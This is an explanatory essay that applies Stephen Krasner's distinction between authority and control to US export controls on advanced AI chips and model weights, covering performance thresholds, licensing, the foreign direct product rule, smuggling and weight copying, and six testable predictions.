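# Krasner's interdependence sovereignty and the enforcement of export controls on AI chips and model weights

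## Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty, and the two things to be controlled

Interdependence sovereignty is a state's capacity to regulate what crosses its borders. The American political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished it from three other things that people also call sovereignty. Governments try to exercise this capacity through export controls, which forbid companies to send certain goods or knowledge to certain countries or users without official approval. Since October 2022 the United States has required such approval for sales to China of the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2025 it issued a similar rule for some trained AI models, but dropped it before firms had to comply. Whether such controls can work depends largely on capacity, which Krasner's distinctions separate from legal right. A government may have the full legal right to restrict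 exports and still fail to stop the goods from leaving.

### The four kinds

Krasner (1999), in *Sovereignty*, identified four senses in which other writers used the word. These needed sorting because writers were using the same word to make different claims. Philpott (2001) recounts in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?* that from the 1970s on, a number of scholars declared sovereignty to be "at bay" or in its twilight, meaning that governments were losing control over flows of money, goods and people. International lawyers usually used the word to mean the recognition of one state by another, so both groups could be right.

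Krasner sorts the four senses of sovereignty by distinguishing authority from control. Authority, as Keohane (2010) explains in *Stephen Krasner*, an essay on Krasner's career, is a recognised right to do certain kinds of things. Control is the ability to bring about an outcome, by force if necessary. A customs officer has the authority to open any suitcase in the arrivals hall, but control over contraband depends on how many officers and scanners there are.

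Interdependence sovereignty concerns only control. In his review, also titled *Sovereignty*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith quotes the book's definition of it as "the ability of public authorities to regulate the flow" of goods, people, capital, pollutants, information and ideas across their state's borders. The illegal drug trade is the usual example of a failure of this control, since governments have an undisputed right to seize cocaine at the border but cocaine still gets through.

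Domestic sovereignty covers both authority and control: how a state organises authority within its territory, and how effectively its officials govern there. Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, the classic theorists of sovereignty, had this sense in mind. They wrote during religious wars and wanted an order that all subjects would accept. A state can have one component without the other. Between 1920 and 1933 the United States had an explicit constitutional power to ban the sale of alcohol, but could not stop Americans from buying it.

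Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside actors from authority within a state's territory. Poland gave up a little of it after the First World War, when it accepted terms for the protection of minorities and agreed not to hold elections on a Saturday, the Jewish Sabbath. Krasner later preferred the term "Vattelian" because, he argued, the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 had almost nothing to do with the principle of non-intervention, which the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel set out a century later. Philpott classes this kind of sovereignty as a matter of authority, while Keohane considers it only partly so. Krasner's wording in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001) supports Keohane, since it refers to excluding outside authority both in law and in fact.

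International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states and the right to make agreements with them. It is purely a matter of authority, and other states can confer it in odd ways. India was a member of the United Nations while it was still a British possession. The Order of Malta, a Catholic order that governs no territory, exchanges diplomats with states.

Krasner separates the four kinds mainly because a state can have some and lack others. He calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, but it kept its Westphalian sovereignty as long as no outsider tried to shape its domestic authority. The eastern European states of the Cold War had recognition and treaties, but the Soviet Union interfered deeply in their governments. Zaire kept its international standing through the 1990s with hardly any effective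 government at home. Members of the European Union used their right to make treaties to set up courts and a monetary authority above themselves, voluntarily giving up some autonomy.

Philpott adds that a state may be well governed, free of foreign authority and recognised by everyone, and still have little interdependence sovereignty, for example because it cannot do much about immigration or investment. This combination matters most for export controls. A rich exporting country that fails to enforce them is likely to have working courts and valid laws, while a controlled product keeps reaching people the country meant to exclude.

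Krasner nevertheless argues in the 2001 article that a loss of interdependence sovereignty implies some loss of domestic sovereignty, at least of the part that consists in control. He reasons that a state that cannot stop illegal drugs from entering will probably also fail to stop people inside the country from taking them. He has imports in mind. With exports, border control also depends on domestic control, because a government that does not know which firms inside the country hold a sensitive item, or how well they guard it, has little chance of catching the item at the border.

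### Border control before globalisation

In the 1990s many writers argued that cheap transport and instant communication had taken away states' power to police their borders. Krasner thought they were wrong to assume that states had ever had it. He had already made this point in "Global Transactions and the Consolidation of Sovereignty" (1989), a chapter written with the political scientist Janice Thomson. *Some Reflections on the Assumptions of the Mainstream International Relations Theory* (Matsuo, 2002) quotes Thomson and Krasner as saying that there was never a "golden age" in which a ruler could nap, sure that no challenge was coming from inside or outside.

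Krasner's (2001) short *Foreign Policy* article, also called *Sovereignty*, gives the historical examples. Within ten years of Martin Luther's protest in Wittenberg, the printing press had spread his ideas all over Europe. No monarch could contain them, and some lost their lands or were beheaded. In the nineteenth century, world financial markets caused booms and busts in Latin America and, to a lesser degree, in Canada, the United States and Europe. The Great Depression, brought on by an international collapse of credit, was much worse than the Asian crisis of the late 1990s. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain exported about twice as much capital around 1900 as Japan did at its late-twentieth-century peak. Tens of millions of Europeans moved overseas in the century before 1914.

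The Reformation was a real failure of control, because rulers tried to keep the pamphlets out and could not. The great migration is weaker evidence of such failure, because the United States set no numerical limit on European immigrants until 1921. When Congress did set one, arrivals from all countries fell from about 805,000 in the year to June 1921 to about 310,000 in the next. The size of a flow before a state tries to limit it is therefore poor evidence of whether the state can control it.

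Krasner's second line of evidence is that states grew as trade did. Since the 1950s taxes and public spending have taken up a rising share of national income in the most advanced economies, and the countries most open to the world economy tend to have the largest welfare programmes. The worst crises of authority have occurred in the most isolated states, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Thomson and Krasner had offered an explanation in 1989, which Lacher (2003) quotes in *Putting the state in its place*. Large-scale exchange needs stable property rights, which only national states can currently provide. On this account strong states made the growth of international commerce possible, and it is a mistake to think that sovereignty and trade conflict. Thomson and Krasner also held that states had gained control over the use of violence across borders.

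All this is good evidence against the idea that globalisation dissolves the state, but much weaker evidence about whether a government can stop a sale. Thomson and Krasner explain why states are good at protecting transactions that buyers, sellers and officials all want to happen, whereas an export control sets the officials against both buyer and seller. Some of the same tools, such as company registers, customs declarations and courts, are useful for both purposes, but their argument does not measure how useful. Krasner's remark in *Foreign Policy* that it has become "easier, not harder" for states to manage flows of goods has a similar limit, because he is describing welfare policy, which cushions workers against foreign competition. A government has no comparable way to soften the effects of a chip that a foreign army is already using.

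Krasner also mentions cases in which control shrank. Many governments that began to run independent monetary policies in the twentieth century later lost the ability or gave it up, as Ecuador did when it adopted the US dollar in 2000. He observes that rulers sometimes strengthen their effective control by abandoning a subject they cannot manage, and he thinks European princes did so with religion after 1648. He notes elsewhere that states unable to control a flow alone may give up some of their autonomy in exchange for help controlling it.

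Philpott's sharpest criticism of the book is that it suffers from selection bias, because Krasner collects breaches of Westphalian sovereignty and never counts the far more numerous occasions on which states respected it. The history of borders has the same problem, since a list of failed controls does not show how often controls worked. That history supports a modest claim, which Krasner repeats in *Abiding Sovereignty*, that states could never take control for granted. It therefore gives no reason to expect an export control to fail merely because the world is now highly connected, or to succeed because the state behind it is strong.

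### The objection that capacity is not sovereignty

The most common criticism of the typology is that it should not include interdependence sovereignty. Philpott writes that he and some other scholars do not accept it as sovereignty, since it involves "mere power, not constitutional authority". On the traditional view, a sovereign is whoever has the final right to decide. A state that fails to catch smugglers has a policing problem, but its right to make and enforce customs law is unchanged.

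Janice Thomson, Krasner's co-author in 1989, developed the objection in a 1995 article. She argued that state control has "waxed and waned enormously", in a phrase Goldsmith quotes, across periods, regions and subjects, while states have claimed ultimate authority continuously for more than three centuries. If sovereignty meant control, it would have fluctuated too. She also made a theoretical argument, which Lacher sets out at length, that a sovereign state has the right to decide what counts as political. It can put a subject under public authority or leave it to private business. If that business then spreads abroad, the state has lost nothing, because it chose to leave the subject to business and can reverse that choice.

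Advanced chips fit this description well. Selling them to most Chinese customers was ordinary commerce until the US government decided in 2022 that it was a matter of national security. Thomson would count that decision itself as an exercise of sovereignty, whether or not the chips stopped reaching China.

Lacher doubts that a state can redraw the line so freely. He argues that once a state has defined an activity as economic, the activity can spread across territory in ways that go far beyond trade between national economies. The chip industry illustrates his point. Firms in California design most of the leading AI processors, a Taiwanese company manufactures them using Dutch machines, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. By the time a government decides to treat such an industry as political again, much of what it wants to control is in other countries.

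Krasner concedes nearly all of the objection to the name "interdependence sovereignty." He says that the issue is control and that nobody is challenging the right of states to manage their borders. He included the term because people use the word "sovereignty" in this sense. Philpott, despite his objections, calls the resulting typology progressive and its distinctions necessary for describing political reality. In *Abiding Sovereignty*, Krasner also argues that a loss of control can bring on a crisis of authority, though such a crisis is not enough by itself to produce new structures of authority. If that is right, the capacity to control at least supports sovereignty in the traditional sense, and a state that issues rules everyone evades risks some of its authority as well. How much is hard to say, since decades of failure against the drug trade have not led anyone to question the right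 of the United States to police its frontier.

Readers who want to reserve "sovereignty" for authority can replace "interdependence sovereignty" with "border capacity" without changing any claim about chips. A weakness that matters more in practice is that Krasner, as Goldsmith notes, gives little space to domestic and interdependence sovereignty and focuses his book on the Westphalian and international legal kinds. He therefore defines border control and argues that it was never secure, but offers no theory of when it succeeds. Such a theory has to come from the particular things a state is trying to control and how they move.

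### AI chips and model weights

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does far more of these multiplications at once than a laptop's main processor. It also needs very fast memory beside it, or it would spend most of its time waiting for data. Nvidia, an American company, sells the largest share of AI chips. Buyers who train large models install thousands of them in data centres with their own power supply and cooling.

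The American rules need a way to tell such a chip from the one in a games console, and since October 2023 they have relied chiefly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations that a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800 in the 2023 rules. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after those rules appeared, performs 148 trillion such operations and comes to 2,368. (A second test, of performance relative to the size of the chip, catches some chips below the main threshold.)

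Model weights, unlike chips, can be stored as a file. A modern AI model is in effect a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the formula on examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. The weights are the final values of those numbers. Together with the model's architecture, which is the layout of the formula, they make up the working model. Training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about nineteen minutes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would take a little over two hours.

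Outsiders' access to a model's weights depends on how the developer releases the model. With a hosted model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, users send questions over a network to the provider's machines, which run the model and send back only the answers. Users never have custody of the weights, meaning possession of the file, so the provider can keep records, turn customers away and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer puts the file on the internet for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Each person who downloads it has custody of a complete copy, which the developer cannot recall. An intermediate case is weights that a company keeps to itself but that a thief or a disloyal employee might take.

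Krasner's definition covers both AI chips and model weights, because it names both goods and information. But the two behave very differently at a border. Chips are manufactured articles with serial numbers, in limited supply, and whoever sells one no longer has it. Copying weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. The two are also linked, since weights are useless without chips to run them on, and a foreign laboratory with enough chips can train its own weights.

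### How a licence works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers most export controls on commercial goods. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are now based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters must work out whether a particular transfer needs a licence, meaning official permission for that transfer, but the great majority of goods do not need one.

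An exporter first checks the item against BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and a technical description. The TPP thresholds are part of such a description. The exporter then checks the destination, because an item that needs a licence for China may need none for Canada. The third check is the customer, because BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people to whom sales need a licence even when the item would otherwise not need one. Lastly, the exporter checks the intended use, since work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, among other things, has its own licence requirement.

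An exporter that concludes it needs a licence applies to BIS, describing the item, the quantity, the buyer and the purpose. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, then approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it. For some combinations of item and destination, officials must begin from a presumption of denial under the regulations, so the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Licence requirements can also apply after the first export. For example, a distributor in Malaysia who received an American chip lawfully may need a further licence to send it on to China, which counts as a re-export. A person who breaks the rules wilfully faces up to twenty years in prison.

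Export controls rely mainly on private firms. The seller classifies its own product, checks its own customer and files its own declaration, and officials see only a small part of what passes. A licence is an act of authority in Krasner's sense, but it becomes control only if the seller is honest and careful, the buyer has told the truth, and somebody would notice if a shipment was diverted. Diverted chips can be noticed at several points, because a server holding eight of them weighs more than a hundred kilograms and normally passes through a freight company, an airline and at least one customs office, all of which keep records. A file of model weights can leave over an ordinary internet connection, without a carrier or a customs form, and the company that owns it still has the original and may not know that it has been copied.

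## Turning the typology into predictions that can fail

Krasner's typology makes no predictions by itself, and he wrote about neither AI chips nor model weights. The typology separates a state's right to control a flow from its ability to do so, and does not settle whether a given state has either. A reader could accept all four kinds of sovereignty and expect the American chip rules either to succeed or to fail completely. The contrast between a crated server and a file suggests that a government should find chips much easier to hold back than weights, but this does not follow from the typology.

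Deriving a prediction from Krasner's typology requires added premises about what is moving and who is moving it. Krasner argues that states could never take control of flows for granted, and that a state unable to manage a flow alone sometimes gives up autonomy in exchange for help and sometimes drops the issue. Any further claim, including any about which flows are easy to control, is an inference from other evidence, and mistakes in it should not be attributed to Krasner.

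### Six properties of a flow

The closest published list is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which compares computing hardware, data, algorithms, talent and trained models to find which a government could most easily regulate. It uses four properties: how easily outsiders can detect the thing, how easily its holder can exclude others from it, how easily anyone can measure it, and how few suppliers there are. The paper rates hardware high on all four. It rates a trained model low on detection and measurement, medium on exclusion and high on concentration of supply. These ratings are judgements about regulation in general, much of which happens inside a country, so a border control calls for a slightly different list, with six properties.

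The number of sources comes first, because a buyer refused by a sole supplier has nowhere else to go. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival supplier cannot appear quickly. Models have more sources. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 with a promise to publish the weights. When British and American government testers set it a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. A foreign user refused by an American company can therefore find a substitute, though a weaker one for that task.

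Officials also need units they can count. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can find an empty slot in a rack, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so its theft leaves no gap. A regulator can count the operations used to train a model, and the American rule of January 2025 used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. That number identifies which models to control, but doesn't show how many copies exist or where they are.

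Whether a good can be copied matters more than any other property, because it determines how much a partly successful control achieves. If officials stop nine of every ten equal-sized consignments of smuggled chips, the smugglers' customers receive a tenth of what they ordered, and the control has mostly worked. If a company's guards stop nine of every ten attempts to take a file, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent, after ten attempts and about 90 per cent after twenty-two. A single success gives the thief the whole file. Sastry and colleagues discuss a related "copy problem" with published research, which stays in circulation after the original website removes it.

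The fourth property is whether anyone can see the crossing. This is narrower than what Sastry and colleagues mean by detection, which concerns large training runs in data centres. A government might easily find a finished data centre after missing every shipment that went into it.

A government must deal with whoever holds the chips or weights, and holders differ in whether they have their own reasons to comply. A cloud company that rents out processors keeps control of them because it can disconnect its users, while a company that sells processors gives up that control. The developer of a hosted model has an expensive asset to protect and would guard its weights without any law, although perhaps less well than a government would like. A reseller in a third country has an incentive not to comply because it profits from each sale, and a developer that publishes its weights wants them to spread.

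Finally, the receiving state may not share the controller's aim. When two customs services both want to stop a shipment, they have two chances to find it and can exchange records. The forbidden destination of an export control usually does not want to help, and it may help the buyer instead. The states in between vary much more in their willingness to help.

### Testing the list on Krasner's flows

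History allows a rough test of the list on several of the flows that Krasner's definition names.

The six properties do not simply add up, because a very bad result on visibility can outweigh good results elsewhere. Krasner recalls that plummeting grain prices in the late nineteenth century allowed the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck to unite landowners and heavy industry behind protective tariffs. That bargain was worth making only because customs officers could see imported grain and tax it. Cocaine does well on several of the properties, since officials can weigh it, nobody can copy it, and the governments of the receiving states want to stop it. The trade still survives because a small parcel is worth a great deal and inspectors can open only a few containers.

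People can be counted, cannot be copied and must cross a border in person. Emigration from East Germany is the closest match to an export control, because the receiving state, West Germany, welcomed the arrivals. Around three million people left before August 1961, when the East German government closed the border in Berlin and began to build the wall. Unauthorised departures then fell to a small fraction of their earlier rate. A state can therefore control the exit of something visible without the receiving state's help, but East Germany needed a fortified border and guards with orders to shoot.

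Money moves as fast as a file but cannot be copied like one, because a bank that credits one account has to debit another. Krasner attributes the retreat from national monetary policy partly to the size of short-term capital flows, which suggests that they are hard to stop at a border. Governments have had more success controlling them through intermediaries. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state at the hub of a network, such as the one that carries messages between banks, can cut off an adversary or watch the traffic. In this respect capital is a better guide to hosted models than goods are, because access to them also depends on a provider that can refuse a customer.

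Cases involving information support the list most clearly. Any printer could copy Luther's pamphlets, and some rulers welcomed them because the Reformation helped to justify secular authority against the Church. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but academic papers and open-source software spread the methods anyway, and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. China's filtering of foreign websites is a partial exception, since it keeps much foreign news from most of the population. But the Chinese state controls the few companies that carry international traffic, blocks sites it can name in advance, and loses little if some readers get round the filter, whereas a state trying to keep a set of weights from a foreign intelligence service fails if even one copy gets out.

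Controls can also change the properties of a flow. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Denial was easy because the American government ran the satellites. Europe, Russia and China responded by building or reviving their own navigation systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, so users now have four providers instead of one. Woodward and Rogoyski expect frontier AI to follow the same path. If they are right, a control that works well at first may weaken because it prompts others to build alternatives.

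### A rack and a file

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 processors that work as one machine. The technology site TechRadar reported in 2024 that it weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of AI chips. Just ten thousand would fill 139 of these racks, which would weigh about 189 tonnes and draw nearly 17 megawatts. No cargo aircraft in regular service could carry them all in one flight. The buyer would need freight companies, customs declarations and a building with a very large electricity supply.

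The power demand continues after the shipment. Sastry and colleagues think that most large data centres are easy to identify in satellite images, but that an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial site. The images also do not show whose models are running in a building.

Smugglers need not move whole racks, however. Lenovo's product guide for the successor machine, the GB300, lists 18 compute trays per rack, each weighing 29 kilograms and holding four processors. Trays for ten thousand processors would weigh about 73 tonnes, and a buyer would still need the racks' power supply and cooling system to run them. But the trays can be shipped separately, and one person can carry a tray. The weight of a rack therefore protects well against a large diversion in a few shipments, but much less well against many small ones.

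Suppose the file holds a model with two trillion weights, a realistic size since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. At one byte per weight, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours. At ten gigabits per second, the transfer would take about 27 minutes.

Those times assume the connection runs at full speed. To avoid a conspicuous surge in traffic, a thief could send the file at ten megabits per second, a speed available on many home connections, and finish in eighteen and a half days. The thief could also avoid the network by carrying the file out on a storage drive. Lenovo's tray accepts 7.68-terabyte drives, and one would hold three copies.

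A thief also needs hardware to run the weights, so chip controls and weight controls support each other to some extent. Each processor in the GB300 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. Two terabytes of weights therefore need at least seven processors just to hold them, which means two trays weighing 58 kilograms together. A service with millions of users would need far more. Scarce chips can limit how widely a foreign holder uses a stolen or published model, but they are unlikely to stop someone who needs to run only one copy.

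### Chips that never cross an American border

Krasner's definition concerns movements across a state's own borders, and much of the trade in AI chips never crosses an American border. Nvidia counts more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries in the supply chain for Vera Rubin, its 2026 generation of racks. About 150 of its partners are in Taiwan, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. A server can travel from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia, and from there to China, without going through American customs. On a strict reading of the definition, that journey concerns the interdependence sovereignty of Taiwan, Malaysia and China, but not that of the United States.

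Some production is moving to the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron has opened a 324,000-square-foot plant in Texas that builds Nvidia's systems. Exports from that plant cross the American border, but the plant doesn't bring the rest of the trade under American border controls.

The strict definition is more useful than one that covers any movement a state tries to regulate, because it shows what the United States has to do to control chips abroad. American law covers some chips made in other countries, which gives Washington a claim of authority over foreign companies, but control still depends on what happens in foreign ports and warehouses. Washington can try to enforce its rules there without the local government's consent, which intrudes on that state's Westphalian sovereignty, or it can obtain an agreement, in which case both states use their international legal sovereignty.

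### Six predictions

Few companies make these chips, and the chips can be counted but not copied, so a control should limit how many forbidden buyers obtain. Some should still get through, because trays are portable and resellers profit. Predicting only that some chips will leak is too safe, because that is already true. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a network that the US Justice Department accuses of smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. The prediction should be about scale. If a control partly succeeds, forbidden buyers will get less than half of the computing power they would have bought without it, and will pay well above ordinary prices. The threshold of half is a judgement, and nobody can observe what buyers would have done without the control, so prices are easier to check.

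Model weights lack most of the properties that make border controls effective, so customs officers and network monitors will probably fail to stop them. A government that still wants control would then have to turn to whoever holds the file. Krasner linked border control to domestic control, but extending that link to a company's computer security is an inference.

Once a model's weights are published, the government has no single holder to turn to. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions from one jurisdiction are unlikely to contain models that people everywhere can copy. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and many of its users post altered versions of models made by others.

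The prediction about other states also extends Krasner's account. He described governments that give up some of their own autonomy in exchange for help controlling a cross-border flow. A powerful government may instead press weaker ones to give up some of theirs, and the location of the chip factories gives the United States a strong reason to do so. The pressure may include offers, such as access to chips or models for states that cooperate, as well as threats.

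Legal authority should grow faster than control, because a ministry can extend a rule by publishing a notice, while better control takes inspectors, engineers and foreign cooperation. Krasner's remark that rulers give up authority over issues they cannot control suggests the opposite. The January 2025 rule on model weights is an example of such retreat, since it covered only models whose developers had kept the weights private. An account that allows for both expansion and retreat cannot fail, so the prediction here is that legal authority will expand.

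Only some of these predictions test Krasner's typology. Those about leaking chips, escaping files and publication rest almost wholly on the properties of the flow, and an economist could have made them without the concept of interdependence sovereignty. The sixth prediction is the strongest test of his distinction between authority and control. If each extension of the law brought a matching gain in control, the distinction would add little to an account of export controls.

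A rise in prosecutions may mean more smuggling or better policing, and undetected thefts do not appear in the statistics. Black-market prices and inspections of randomly chosen sites are better evidence. Cases that were public by 2026 can illustrate a prediction but cannot count as successful forecasts. For example, an American order of June 2026 required Anthropic to obtain licences before foreigners could use its two most advanced models. This fits the predicted shift in enforcement from borders to firms.

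| No. | Prediction | What comes from Krasner | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips leak, but forbidden buyers get less than half of the computing power they would buy freely, and pay well above the ordinary price. | No state can take control of a flow for granted. | Random inspections find almost no chips missing, or smuggled chips sell near the ordinary price in quantities that fill large data centres. |
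| 2 | Customs checks and network monitoring do not stop model weights from leaving. | A state may have the right to control a flow and lack the ability. | Officials repeatedly intercept weights in transit without a warning from the company that held them. |
| 3 | Control over weights and hosted models moves from the border to the firms that hold them. | Border control and domestic control are linked (he argued this for imports). | Governments rely mainly on customs or network filters, or firms under strict duties lose weights as often as other firms do. |
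| 4 | Nobody can reverse the publication of weights. | Only the example of the Reformation pamphlets. | After an order to withdraw a model, foreign users who still want it can no longer find working copies. |
| 5 | The United States presses the states that make chips or handle them in transit to enforce its controls. | States that cannot control a flow alone trade autonomy for help. | Diversion falls steeply while the United States acts alone and the other states change nothing. |
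| 6 | Legal claims grow faster than the means of enforcing them. | Authority and control can come apart. | Inspections and detection grow as fast as the rules, or the government repeals the rules it cannot enforce. |

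## Deciding what counts as an export

Before a government can enforce an export control, it has to define the controlled item and the act that counts as exporting it. Defining the act is seldom difficult for a physical machine, but it is the main problem for a file, and the United States and China define the export of a file differently.

### Naming the chip

The Commerce Control List puts AI chips mainly under two codes, 3A090 and 4A090. The first digit is the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter is the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology, meaning know-how). Code 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and other assemblies that contain them, so installing a chip in a server does not avoid the controls.

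Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mostly on its TPP, which the regulations define as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which engineers count as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

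A buyer could try to get round that threshold by ordering many weaker chips and linking them together. The regulations therefore add a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.5. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 still falls into the strictest tier, 3A090.a, if its density reaches 5.92. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, or a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6.

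Nvidia's H20 falls just below the thresholds in 3A090.b. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, and the threshold is 2,400. Its performance density is 2.9, on silicon the same size as the H100's, and the threshold is 3.2. A version 2 per cent faster would have been covered by 3A090.b.

The thresholds had already moved once by then. When BIS created the two codes in October 2022, they covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early form of the measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the A100 and H100 among the chips that the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted. Nvidia kept the computing speed of both chips, slowed their links to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS replaced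 the link test with a density test, which covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia followed with the H20. BIS later extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, as CSIS describes.

That extension accounts for memory speed, which TPP leaves out. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic, but running a finished one often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, and the H20 reads memory faster than the H100 does. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or link speed, needed a licence for China. It reversed course that summer. In January 2026 it kept the classification but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. This made the H200, the H100's successor, eligible for case-by-case review, since it has the same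 TPP as the H100 and falls within both limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, changed the chip controls mainly by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. (Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" throughout.) A separate part of the rule covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

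A numerical definition makes one part of enforcement easy, because anyone can calculate from the data sheet whether a chip is controlled, and a laboratory can check the data sheet. But the seller can make the same calculation and may design the best chip that the rule allows. This complicates the prediction that forbidden buyers will get less than half of the computing power they would otherwise have bought, because the H800s and H20s that Chinese firms bought lawfully count towards what they got. The prediction can therefore fail even without smuggling.

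### Chips made abroad with American tools

The United States claims authority over chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere through the foreign direct product rule. The idea is decades old, and BIS has written several versions for particular targets. To fall under the version for AI chips, an item must meet the performance tests of 3A090 or 4A090. It must also be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. Chips made outside China nearly always meet this second condition, because practically every advanced chip plant uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most chip designers use software from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys.

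The chip is then "subject to the EAR", and a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia follows the American licence rules as if it had left from California. A Taiwanese-made chip bound for a Canadian company is also subject to the regulations but normally needs no licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that the November rule kept this worldwide jurisdiction but removed most of the January 2025 rule that had introduced it.

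In 2020, BIS showed how much the claim could achieve when it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that May and ended shipments in September. Washington relied on TSMC's need for American machines, spare parts and customers, all of which BIS could restrict, and posted no inspectors at Taiwanese ports.

A manufacturer can only comply if it knows what it is making, but a foundry such as TSMC receives a design file from a customer and cannot always tell what the finished processor will do or who will end up with it. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that any logic chip made on an advanced process is a 3A090.a chip for data centres, unless the designer has approved status or someone trustworthy shows otherwise, for instance by confirming that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors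 (the H100 has 80 billion). According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrows the ways of rebutting the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters. BIS says the aim is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

### Power over a hub

None of this depends on a border, and Farrell and Newman explain it better than Krasner does. In "Weaponized Interdependence" (*International Security*, 2019), they argue that global economic networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each new participant gains most by joining where everyone else already is. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their two main cases were SWIFT, the bank messaging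 network, and the internet.

Chips fit this account closely because chip design software and chip-making machines are hubs, much of the industry that supplies them is American, and the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS the means to use them. Krasner's definition of interdependence sovereignty doesn't cover a shipment of chips from Taiwan to Malaysia, yet the United States has considerable power over whether TSMC makes those chips.

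Each new payment message goes through SWIFT, so a bank that loses access is cut off at once. A chip, by contrast, passes through TSMC only once. After that, a reseller in Bangkok can sell it on without going through any hub, and it keeps working for years. Control of the hub therefore governs the supply of new chips but has little effect on those already sold. Monitoring is also weaker, since TSMC knows its customers and Nvidia knows its first buyers, but neither routinely knows who the third owner is. The foundry presumption of January 2025 is an attempt to get more information from a hub that was already effective at refusing orders.

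Krasner is more helpful on how export controls affect other states. When a Taiwanese company drops a customer because of a regulation written in Washington, Taiwan's Westphalian sovereignty comes into question. Krasner's distinction between authority and control also shows the limit of American power over TSMC. The United States still has authority over a chip in Bangkok, but it cannot use its power over TSMC to control that chip.

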